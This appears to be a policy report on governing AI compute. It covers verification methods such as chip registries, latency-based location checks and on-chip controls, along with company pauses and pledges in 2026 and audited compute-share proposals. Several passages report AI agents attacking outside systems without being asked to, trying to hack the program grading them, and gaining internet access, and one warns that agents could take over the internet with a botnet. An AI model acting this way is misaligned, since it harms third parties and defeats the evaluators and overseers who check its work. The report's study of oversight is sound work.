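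The cap on speed applies to inference, which MIRI's thresholds leave out. It limits how fast a system of connected models can compute, including when it uses extra inference to make up for less training. This limit is also generous, at very roughly a thousand times the highest estimate for the human brain that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite. Regulators would have to decide when many cooperating programs count as one system.

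MIRI would leave inference mostly unrestricted because its researchers think it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing model is doing something dangerous. They accept that an agreement reached after someone had trained a dangerous model would also have to require supervision of inference, which would be more intrusive.

Aguirre's cap would therefore be much easier to enforce but might allow something dangerous. MIRI's cap leaves a larger margin for error, but inspectors would have to look for equipment that a small company can afford. Aguirre concedes that his cap may have to be lowered over time as algorithms improve. He also expects faster hardware to bring smaller groups of chips under the rules, and eventually perhaps single chips.

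### What inspectors can check with existing technology

Two of these papers grade verification methods by how ready they are. The papers aren't fully independent, since Ansari cites the earlier one, whose authors all work at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty.

| Method | What it can show | Barnett and colleagues | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment records and chip registries | Who received the chips | High | Near-term |
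| Inspections of data centres | How many chips are there | High | Usable now |
| Measurements of power and network traffic | Roughly what kind of job is running | High | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Low | Near-term in software |
| Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Low | Needs research |
| Off-switches built into chips | Nothing by themselves, but they can stop a chip | Low | Needs research |

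A registry of chips not yet made would need little new technology. Manufacturers know who buys their products, and the registry could track each chip by serial number until someone certified its destruction. Chips already sold are a bigger problem. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025 for 660 groups of 1,000 H100s, and finding them would mostly be up to the Chinese authorities.

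Inspectors could easily recognise a data centre once inside. Governments already supervise other private industries continuously. American regulators keep two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites around the world. Ansari's main doubt about inspections is how much labour they would take.

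Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing just by counting them. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could install slower cables that let a data centre run models for customers but not train large ones. Software can also classify jobs from their power use, network traffic and chip activity. In tests that Ansari describes, such software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

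That accuracy applies to cooperative operators. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to fool it. False alarms would be a burden even if everyone were honest. Suppose one job in 100 is a banned run and the software misjudges 5% of jobs of either kind. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would catch 95 of the 100 banned ones and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one alarm in six would be real. Inspectors would need a further check. The draft treaty suggests having operators declare what each job does, then rerunning some jobs to see whether the declarations were true.

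### Location checks and controls inside the chip

The most promising location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures the time t until the reply arrives. The chip's distance from the server can then be no more than

ct / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. Cables and equipment slow the signal down, so the chip is usually much closer than that. An owner can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but not speed it up to make it seem nearer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

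Nvidia has already built software that works in a similar way. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes an optional program, first available for Blackwell chips, that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The estimate is about as precise as those of other internet-based location services.

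The American chip industry has nevertheless questioned whether the law could require such checks. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this, but its own software makes his account credible.

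The bill might not lead to location checks anyway. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March would let the Commerce Department choose periodic audits instead. That version doesn't require the audits to be unannounced, so owners could move chips before the auditors arrived.

Location checks suit export controls better than they suit a cap on training, because a chip can be where its owner says it is and still be used for a banned training run. The owner also has to install Nvidia's program, and a smuggler can choose not to.

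To catch that, the chip could count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, and an owner may be able to tamper with them. Researchers have proposed more secure designs. One would add 10,000 tiny circuits to each chip, each of which would stop working unless it regularly received a valid licence. At 40,000 transistors each, they would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks protecting the circuits against tampering would require making them larger. Another design seals the AI chip in a case with a second processor, which checks the chip's instructions and erases the secret keys if someone opens the case.

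*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes chips that halt automatically after a set number of operations, as part of a "Compute Pause Button". It acknowledges that the hardware is not ready. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave on-chip controls their lowest grade, for technology that lacks even working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the chips and another four years for enough of them to come into use. If work began at the start of 2027, enough would be in use between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034. MIRI hopes that adding controls to existing chips could shorten the four-year rollout to one or two years, provided that governments already knew where the chips were.

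Aguirre is more optimistic and writes that the relevant chips already contain the hardware for a first version of these controls. The H100 has some of the parts, including secret keys built in at the factory and a protected mode that lets others check what software the chip is running. But Nvidia designed these parts to protect cloud customers' data, and they do much less to stop an owner with physical access from tampering with the chip. Ansari also reported in April 2026 that the protected mode did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, as all frontier training is.

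A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but defeating those on thousands would be very expensive. Ansari therefore argues that the controls don't have to be perfect. For companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying, and if a government tampers with its own chips, the tampering should leave traces that inspectors can find. A secret flaw added during design or manufacturing would be more serious because it would affect every chip. The United States and China would each want to confirm that the other's new chips contained the promised controls, and Barnett and colleagues also give their lowest grade to the methods for checking this.

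### Privacy and the concentration of power

At MIRI's figure of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, a training run at the 10^22 threshold would cost about $10,000. Under the draft treaty, a university in any member country that wanted to exceed the threshold would need the consent of American and Chinese inspectors and would have to let officials see its training data. The draft requires a record of who looks at the data and forbids inspectors to take any away, but a hospital might still hesitate to train a model on patients' records. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology and other uses that officials consider safe.

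Aguirre answers the privacy objection by saying that his rules would affect only a few large companies, and that regulators could collect measurements without seeing any data or models. This answer is plausible for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, but much less so for a treaty that covers anyone with more than 16 H100s. Ansari thinks that privacy and strict verification will always conflict to some extent, even with better engineering.

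Built-in off-switches raise a different objection, which is that whoever controlled them could threaten other countries' companies and public services. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products give the United States hidden access. Nvidia denies that they do. Some researchers would require several governments to agree before anyone could disable a chip. That would make abuse harder, but if every government had to agree, a country that broke the treaty could protect its own chips by refusing. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this power.

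Governments could also misuse these systems at home. Ansari warns that established AI companies could use control over compute to keep out competitors, and that authoritarian governments could abuse it. A register of AI researchers would have similar dangers. The draft treaty's drafters admit that parts of their plan could serve authoritarian ends, but argue that the present course is much worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they write, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards.

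Their reply is most persuasive to people who expect superintelligence soon and think someone could control it, but the treaty is mainly meant to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control. It is consistent to fear both outcomes, but someone who thinks superintelligence is unlikely for decades would be accepting a great deal of surveillance now to avoid a distant danger.

The draft treaty has no end date. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This would stop a government from joining, building up its chip industry under the treaty's protection and then leaving. It would also make it very hard for voters to withdraw their country from a system they had come to regard as abusive. A treaty that expired unless governments renewed it would be easier to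 leave, but companies that wanted to resume large training runs would then only have to persuade one leading government not to renew it.

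## What companies, governments and the public did in 2026

In 2026, American AI companies stopped or delayed some of their most valuable work several times, usually for a few weeks at most. They did this while competing for customers and investors, so these decisions are better evidence about incentives than a model or a historical analogy. They show how much restraint was possible that year without a limit that applied to every company.

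### The government makes Anthropic withdraw two models

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was an export control, but it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the company said it would have to switch off both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

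The government used existing powers and didn't have to search for hidden equipment. Anthropic runs its models in data centres and sells access over the internet, so it can cut off everyone's access at once. No government could do the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

This weakens the premise that nobody can bind developers, at least when a state is dealing with a company on its own territory. But the order applied only to Anthropic, and it restricted who could use two finished models. It did not limit the compute Anthropic could use to train later ones.

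The withdrawal doesn't seem to have done lasting commercial harm. It lasted for the final 19 days of a quarter in which Anthropic still made an operating profit, and the company's revenue grew strongly the next quarter. But customers who expect a product back within weeks may wait for it, and a permanent ban would give them a reason to leave.

### Employees ask for a slower pace

In July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Many people in these jobs own shares in their employers, so they had a financial reason not to sign. But signing took little effort and didn't commit anyone to working more slowly.

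Employees may still matter more in AI than in most industries, because so few people can do the most advanced work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that holds back can gain staff by doing so, which partly offsets what it loses to rivals.

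Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the practice but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think Anthropic wants praised. He also points out that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to influence its rivals encourages them to race towards superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, but thinks it is worth it because a leading company has more influence over the others.

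### OpenAI's pauses

In the summer, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The agents also tried to hack the program that was grading their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but they made it easier to imagine people losing control of AI.

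OpenAI held back some of its work several times between August and October. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow development of its new model, Astra, because of cybersecurity risks. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing well. It then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI described this broader pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Before the pause ended, it also halted the rollout of a new model.

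| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic, on government orders | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |

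These pauses contradict the simplest version of the objection, that a company will never stop while its rivals continue. OpenAI stopped training its best models even though no law required it to and no one else had promised to stop. It probably had selfish reasons as well as public-spirited ones, because a company whose AI attacks strangers can expect lawsuits and new regulation.

However, the pauses restricted OpenAI much less than a compute cap would. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while it repaired its security. If training compute grows fivefold a year, 11 days of growth comes to about 5%. OpenAI resumed once it had better controls, including a ban on live internet access during frontier training, and it released GPT-6.2 in November. A company that pauses to fix a particular fault can expect to resume, but a cap would stop it even if it had fixed every fault it knew about.

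### What the company heads promised in September

On 12 September, a few days after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about the danger to humanity, the company's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

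Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thought current models were far more useful for this, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The game theory left open how much a delay would improve safety. His estimate of this is a judgement by someone with unusual access to the evidence and a large financial interest in the subject.

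The essay's one firm commitment was that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Its other proposals depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wanted rival companies to accept evaluators too, and companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He also wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, also asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and for a law that could block unsafe models.

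Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to admit evaluators as well. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that he welcomed federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for them. He accepted that safety measures would slow progress, but thought they were well worth it. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Musk also rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic, so the two companies are business partners as well as rivals.

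None of the three promised to buy fewer chips or train smaller models. Evaluators inside a company can't slow it down by themselves, but they could help verify a limit if the companies ever agreed on one. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, warned that the companies would still control the terms of any audit until they made firm public commitments.

The difference between what the companies promised and what they requested fits the premise that whoever abstains loses. In a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation Anthropic thought was missing. The difference also fits a stag hunt, in which each player would rather slow down if the others did. The companies' statements can't show which game they are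 playing, because in either one a company gains by persuading its rivals to slow down.

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint promise to develop AI more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei therefore wanted the government's help. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would then be writing the rules for everyone while exempt from the laws meant to restrain them.

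### The charge of commercial motives

Other critics also thought the September essay served Anthropic's business interests. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was arguing for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that competition for profit makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition. The company was about to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf doubted that such a company should have any part in deciding how fast the industry moves.

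A rule that slows every developer equally tends to preserve the leader's position, and large companies can meet expensive safety requirements more easily. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules, but the rules could still be good. DuPont stood to gain from the ban on CFCs, and its support made the ban easier to achieve.

The charge is less convincing when a company delays itself, because the delay gives rivals time to catch up. The company might still benefit if the delay attracts staff or reassures customers and regulators. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its work on safety, although a company may have many reasons for postponing a sale. If restraint were profitable, the objection from incentives would be weaker, but a company that held back for profit would presumably stop once restraint was no longer profitable.

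### Trump's refusal and the White House accord

President Trump opposed any slowdown in AI. On 29 September he said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that he described a race with China in which there would be no second place. The two countries had just agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he didn't want to go much further. "We're leading," he said. "Why would I want to do anything?"

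Trump's remark differs from the usual argument for racing, which is that a country must keep going because its rival won't stop. He saw no need for an agreement when the United States was ahead. Better verification of what China was doing would not change the mind of a leader who thinks this way. He would first have to believe that winning was dangerous or that the American lead was about to disappear.

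On the same day, Trump signed an accord with Amodei, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, during both training and use, and to prevent the models from hacking other systems. At each company, an internal team would oversee these controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and a board committee would read the reports.

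The accord was voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text left open the possibility of making it law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that he also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they had agreed to do. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the AI race would reduce the risks. The accord did nothing to change the race, because it did not limit computing power or the speed of development.

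Still, within 17 days of Amodei's essay, the main American competitors had all signed on to one set of safety practices. They could evidently agree when agreement required little of them. The same government had forced the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models in June, so it could have demanded more in September, but it did not want to.

### Whether the companies slowed down

Anthropic's clearest act of restraint was postponing the pre-training of its next model from November until at least January. Amodei revealed the delay on 30 November in his second essay, saying it was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race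 where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company used the time to move staff to security work, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement and give people time to study each new model. In the same essay, Amodei recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend.

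In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds a 14-day waiting period for each new model absurdly short. If AI needed six more generations to escape human control, as he supposes, the waiting periods would add 84 days in total. Periods of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei had wanted in September. Both estimates of the delay are probably too high, because people and older models would continue the research during the waiting periods.

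The gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much competition matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought 60 to 90 days was right for the industry, but his company adopted only 14 on its own. Competition may not explain the whole gap, since he called the 14-day period an experiment and said it might grow. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should delay unconditionally, even if its rivals don't. Amodei argues that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

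Other evidence suggests that the industry did not slow down much. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and now evaluates Anthropic from the inside, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company that stopped for six weeks and then worked at twice its old speed would be back on schedule after another six weeks. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models for a time but introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month as OpenAI's GPT-6.2.

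In the weeks after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, Anthropic disclosed spending commitments of almost $900 billion and held its record share sale. The commitments are consistent with pacing as Amodei defines it, which means taking enough time to make each model safe without halting training. But they also support the premise that more computing power is still worth buying, or at least that the buyers think so. A company that expected a binding cap on compute would be unlikely to commit so much money to chips and buildings it might not be able to use.

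Investors did not obviously punish restraint. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 in the week before the second essay. On the morning of 30 November, the day it appeared, they were up about 8% at $98.85, and they reached a record later that week. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that investors approved of the six-week delay, though somewhat better evidence that it did not frighten them.

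### What the public wanted

In a September survey, 64% of American adults said AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly". AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

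*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which was Trump's main argument against a slowdown. His argument therefore seems to have had less support than the worry he was dismissing. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of his handling of AI.

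The survey took place about two weeks after Amodei's essay, when warnings about AI were all over the news, so concern may have been temporarily high. Respondents also answered a question about speed that didn't mention any drawbacks of slowing down. Someone who thinks AI is moving too quickly may still oppose a law that makes computers more expensive or less useful. Neither party had broad trust to handle the problem, with 23% of respondents trusting the Democrats, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

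Opinion is more varied in other countries. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned, among the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew asked how people feel about AI rather than how fast it should develop, so these figures can't be compared directly with the AP-NORC result. Pew did not survey China, whose government's view matters most for an international limit.

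### Where governments have stopped data centres

Several governments have limited the building of data centres, some of them before the current alarm about AI. Singapore paused approvals of new ones from 2019 until January 2022 because they used a lot of electricity on a small island. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin from late 2021 because it feared a power shortage. In 2022 the Netherlands suspended permits for the largest data centres for nine months, then restricted where companies could build them. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium after residents objected to a project near the city's drinking-water wells.

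These are legal limits on computing power, and officials adopted them even though the developers expected to make money. They show that people who bear the burdens of a profitable project can sometimes limit it by voting or refusing a permit. Opposition in the United States now comes from supporters of both parties. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, considers a coordinated slowdown highly unrealistic at present, but suggests that governments could restrict the electricity and water that data centres use.

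A local moratorium mostly changes where companies build. While Singapore was turning data centres away, many developers went to the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor. Trump warned that continued opposition in the United States would likewise send data centres abroad. If many places refused them at the same time, companies would find it harder to get enough electricity anywhere, and growth in computing would slow.

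These limits are also easier to negotiate away because people who object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills may accept a data centre that pays for its own power. At the White House in September, Trump said the companies had agreed to give more money to local schools or take steps to reduce energy costs. If such concessions satisfy the neighbours, the data centre goes ahead with as many chips as planned.

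## Plans to restrict what computing is used for

A government can let companies build data centres and still restrict what they do with the chips inside. Several plans from 2026 would reduce the share of compute that AI companies use to develop better models, while letting them keep earning money from the chips that serve customers.

If the incentives are as strong as the industry's spending suggests, a plan of this kind has to meet five conditions:

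1. It leaves companies most of their profit, so that they have less reason to fight it or cheat.
2. It binds the rivals who could otherwise overtake them.
3. Outsiders can check whether companies are complying.
4. Regulators can tighten it as software improves.
5. It survives a change of government.

Some of these conditions conflict. Companies that keep more of their profit have more money for the next round of chips, and a limit that regulators can easily tighten is usually easy for their successors to loosen.

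### Audited compute shares

The most detailed plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish audited figures on how they use their compute, then move most of the compute out of research that makes models more capable. A website with the same title describes the procedure step by step (Dean and Larsen, 2026).

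The company first creates a database of every job its chips run. Each entry gives the type of chip and the hours it ran. Depending on the job, the entry also records the employee or customer behind it, the model, the code or data, and whether the results feed into training. Entries for research jobs also identify any AI agent that started the job and any agents the job started, so an auditor can follow a chain of automated work.

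The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100 hours, and has AI and human reviewers classify the jobs. Capabilities research includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing training data, training more capable models, and running existing models to help with any of this. The company also estimates how many of its chips were idle, for instance because they were spares or waiting to be installed.

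Finally, the company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor checks them. The company also publishes an estimated error rate and describes, say, 30 projects that it did not class as capabilities research, picked at random in proportion to their compute. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these statements where lying has legal consequences, for example in their financial disclosures. They expect this to make chief executives check their staff more carefully.

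Once outsiders can trust the figures, a law or an agreement can set a maximum share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean illustrate the change with a hypothetical company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

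Customers would get about 2.7 times as much compute as before, so the plan could do well on the first condition. The company would lose the future income from models it developed later than it had hoped, but it could keep selling its existing ones.

### The one-year estimate

Larsen and Dean use a slightly stricter limit of 15% for their main forecast. They roughly estimate that starting it in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion from self-improving AI by a year. They published the plan in mid-November, so a January start would almost certainly have to be voluntary. They also warn that they rushed the plan out and aren't very confident about any particular detail.

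The AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress with a model in which developers need compute for experiments, for automated researchers and for training. Cutting all three by the same factor slows progress by a smaller factor, because research doesn't depend entirely on compute. In a simplified version that ignores growth in the number of chips, if a company's compute falls by a factor of k, progress becomes slower by a factor of

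N = k^((a + b) / (1 + b))

Here a measures how strongly research output depends on compute, and b measures how quickly improvements in software become harder to find. If a is 1, research depends entirely on compute and N equals k. With illustrative values of 0.6 for a and 0.8 for b, a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, which is close to the median in simulations with the project's own model.

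A cut from 64% to 15% divides research compute by about 4.3, so with the same values progress becomes about three times slower. Development that would have taken six months then takes about a year and a half, which matches the one-year delay that Larsen and Dean expect. But development that would have taken two years takes more than six, so the delay depends heavily on how close the intelligence explosion is. The project's forecasters think it is very close. If progress is slower than they expect, the same limit would gain more time, at least until the company buys more chips.

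Nobody has tested these forecasts by cutting a leading company's research compute. The project estimated how much research depends on compute partly by polling AI researchers. Its simulations of such cuts also treat development as one continuous training run, although developers sometimes start a new model from scratch. Starting again takes especially long with less compute, so the simulations probably underestimate the delay.

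The forecasts may still be useful for comparing proposals. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the project's modelling to assess the waiting periods that Amodei recommended and the steps that Anthropic took on its own:

| Measure | Modelled delay |
|---|---|
| 15% limit on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
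| 60 to 90 days' wait before using each new model for AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, which Anthropic has adopted | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. Even so, it suggests that Anthropic's most visible act of restraint in 2026 had much less effect than its six-week length implied. The company's researchers could keep improving their methods during that time and use the improvements when training began. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) calls this build-up of unused improvements a software overhang. It can lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes,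 and rivals may steal the improvements in the meantime. This is a good reason to limit research compute as well as training runs.

### Why the share would have to keep falling

A limit expressed as a share of compute has a weakness that grows with the company. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, uses 64 of them for capabilities research, and doubles its total every year. A 15% limit cuts its research to 15 units at first:

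| Years after the limit begins | Total compute | Research at a constant 15% | Share that would keep research at 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| 1 | 200 | 30 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 400 | 60 | 3.8% |
| 3 | 800 | 120 | 1.9% |

After about two years and one month, the company does as much research as it did before the limit. Without the limit, it would have had 256 units of compute for research after two years (64% of its total) instead of 60. The limit has delayed the company's research, but that research is again growing as fast as the company can buy chips. In the separate model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of the tasks that AI can do. By that reasoning, limiting research to a constant share of compute causes a single delay, while a share that keeps falling slows progress for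 as long as it falls.

Better software makes the problem worse. If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a regulator who wants to keep the company's training ability constant has to cut the share sixfold a year, from 15% to 2.5% after one year and about 0.4% after two.

A share that small might be too difficult to check. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a developer that reported 15% might be using 21%, which would weaken the limit but not ruin it. Two years later, when the share should be 3.8%, the possible error would be larger than all the compute the law allowed for research. The 6% is also the designers' own estimate,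 and no company has yet tried the system under this kind of pressure.

A regulator could instead limit research to a fixed number of chip-hours, so that the limit didn't grow with the company. Smaller developers could then catch up until they reached the same limit, whereas under a percentage the company with the most chips can still do the most research. The leaders would probably oppose a fixed limit more strongly.

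Another possibility is to restrict which models may do the research, as Amodei's waiting periods would. A nine-month wait has little effect when models improve slowly, but once AI is improving AI, a nine-month-old model may be far behind the newest one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), a post by two members of the AI Futures Project, finds that limits on compute are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that using both would be ideal. A limit on compute slows development immediately, while a waiting period has more lasting effects. Auditors would still have to examine a company's compute to enforce the waiting period, since the company might otherwise run the new model on chips they couldn't see.

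### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen concede that they have no precise definition of capabilities research. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and easier to sell. They would count any project that improves capabilities at all as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes the rule harder to evade, but some useful safety research would count toward the same 15% limit as new models. They don't think the exact boundary matters much, as long as companies can't make large advances with the compute that falls outside it.

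The project had suggested a way around this problem in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposed requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on "transparent" safety work. Auditors would check that a company had published all its code and results, with limited exceptions, and would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A developer would gain little from disguising a valuable breakthrough as safety research if it then had to share it with competitors. However, publication would also help competitors, including Chinese ones, whenever safety research turned out to have commercial uses.

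One company restraining itself has an easier task. It can define a pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, as the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*. It could tell certain teams to stop and move their members to safety or product work. A law can't refer to one company's internal organisation, and if it did, other companies could reorganise to avoid it.

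Companies might also move research outside the audited data centres. They could buy the results from a start-up, or pose as one of their own customers and use the larger customer share for research. Lifland therefore thinks that auditors must both check the records of the compute they can see and make sure that the company has no other compute. Dean and Larsen add that reports can mislead without an explicit lie, because staff under pressure can gradually stretch the categories, and senior managers may not know about it.

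Rival governments would have more reasons and more ways to cheat. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expresses doubt that verifying only broad totals, such as how compute divides between training and inference, will be enough. Audited shares therefore look more promising within one country, where a court can punish false accounts, than between states that distrust each other.

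### Whether more customers would mean more chips

The plan's main commercial attraction may also weaken it, because companies that put more compute into serving customers may earn more and spend the money on chips. They can then use 15% of the new chips for capabilities research. If the extra income lets the developer in the example multiply its compute by 2.5 each year instead of doubling it, its research returns to the old level after 19 months instead of 25.

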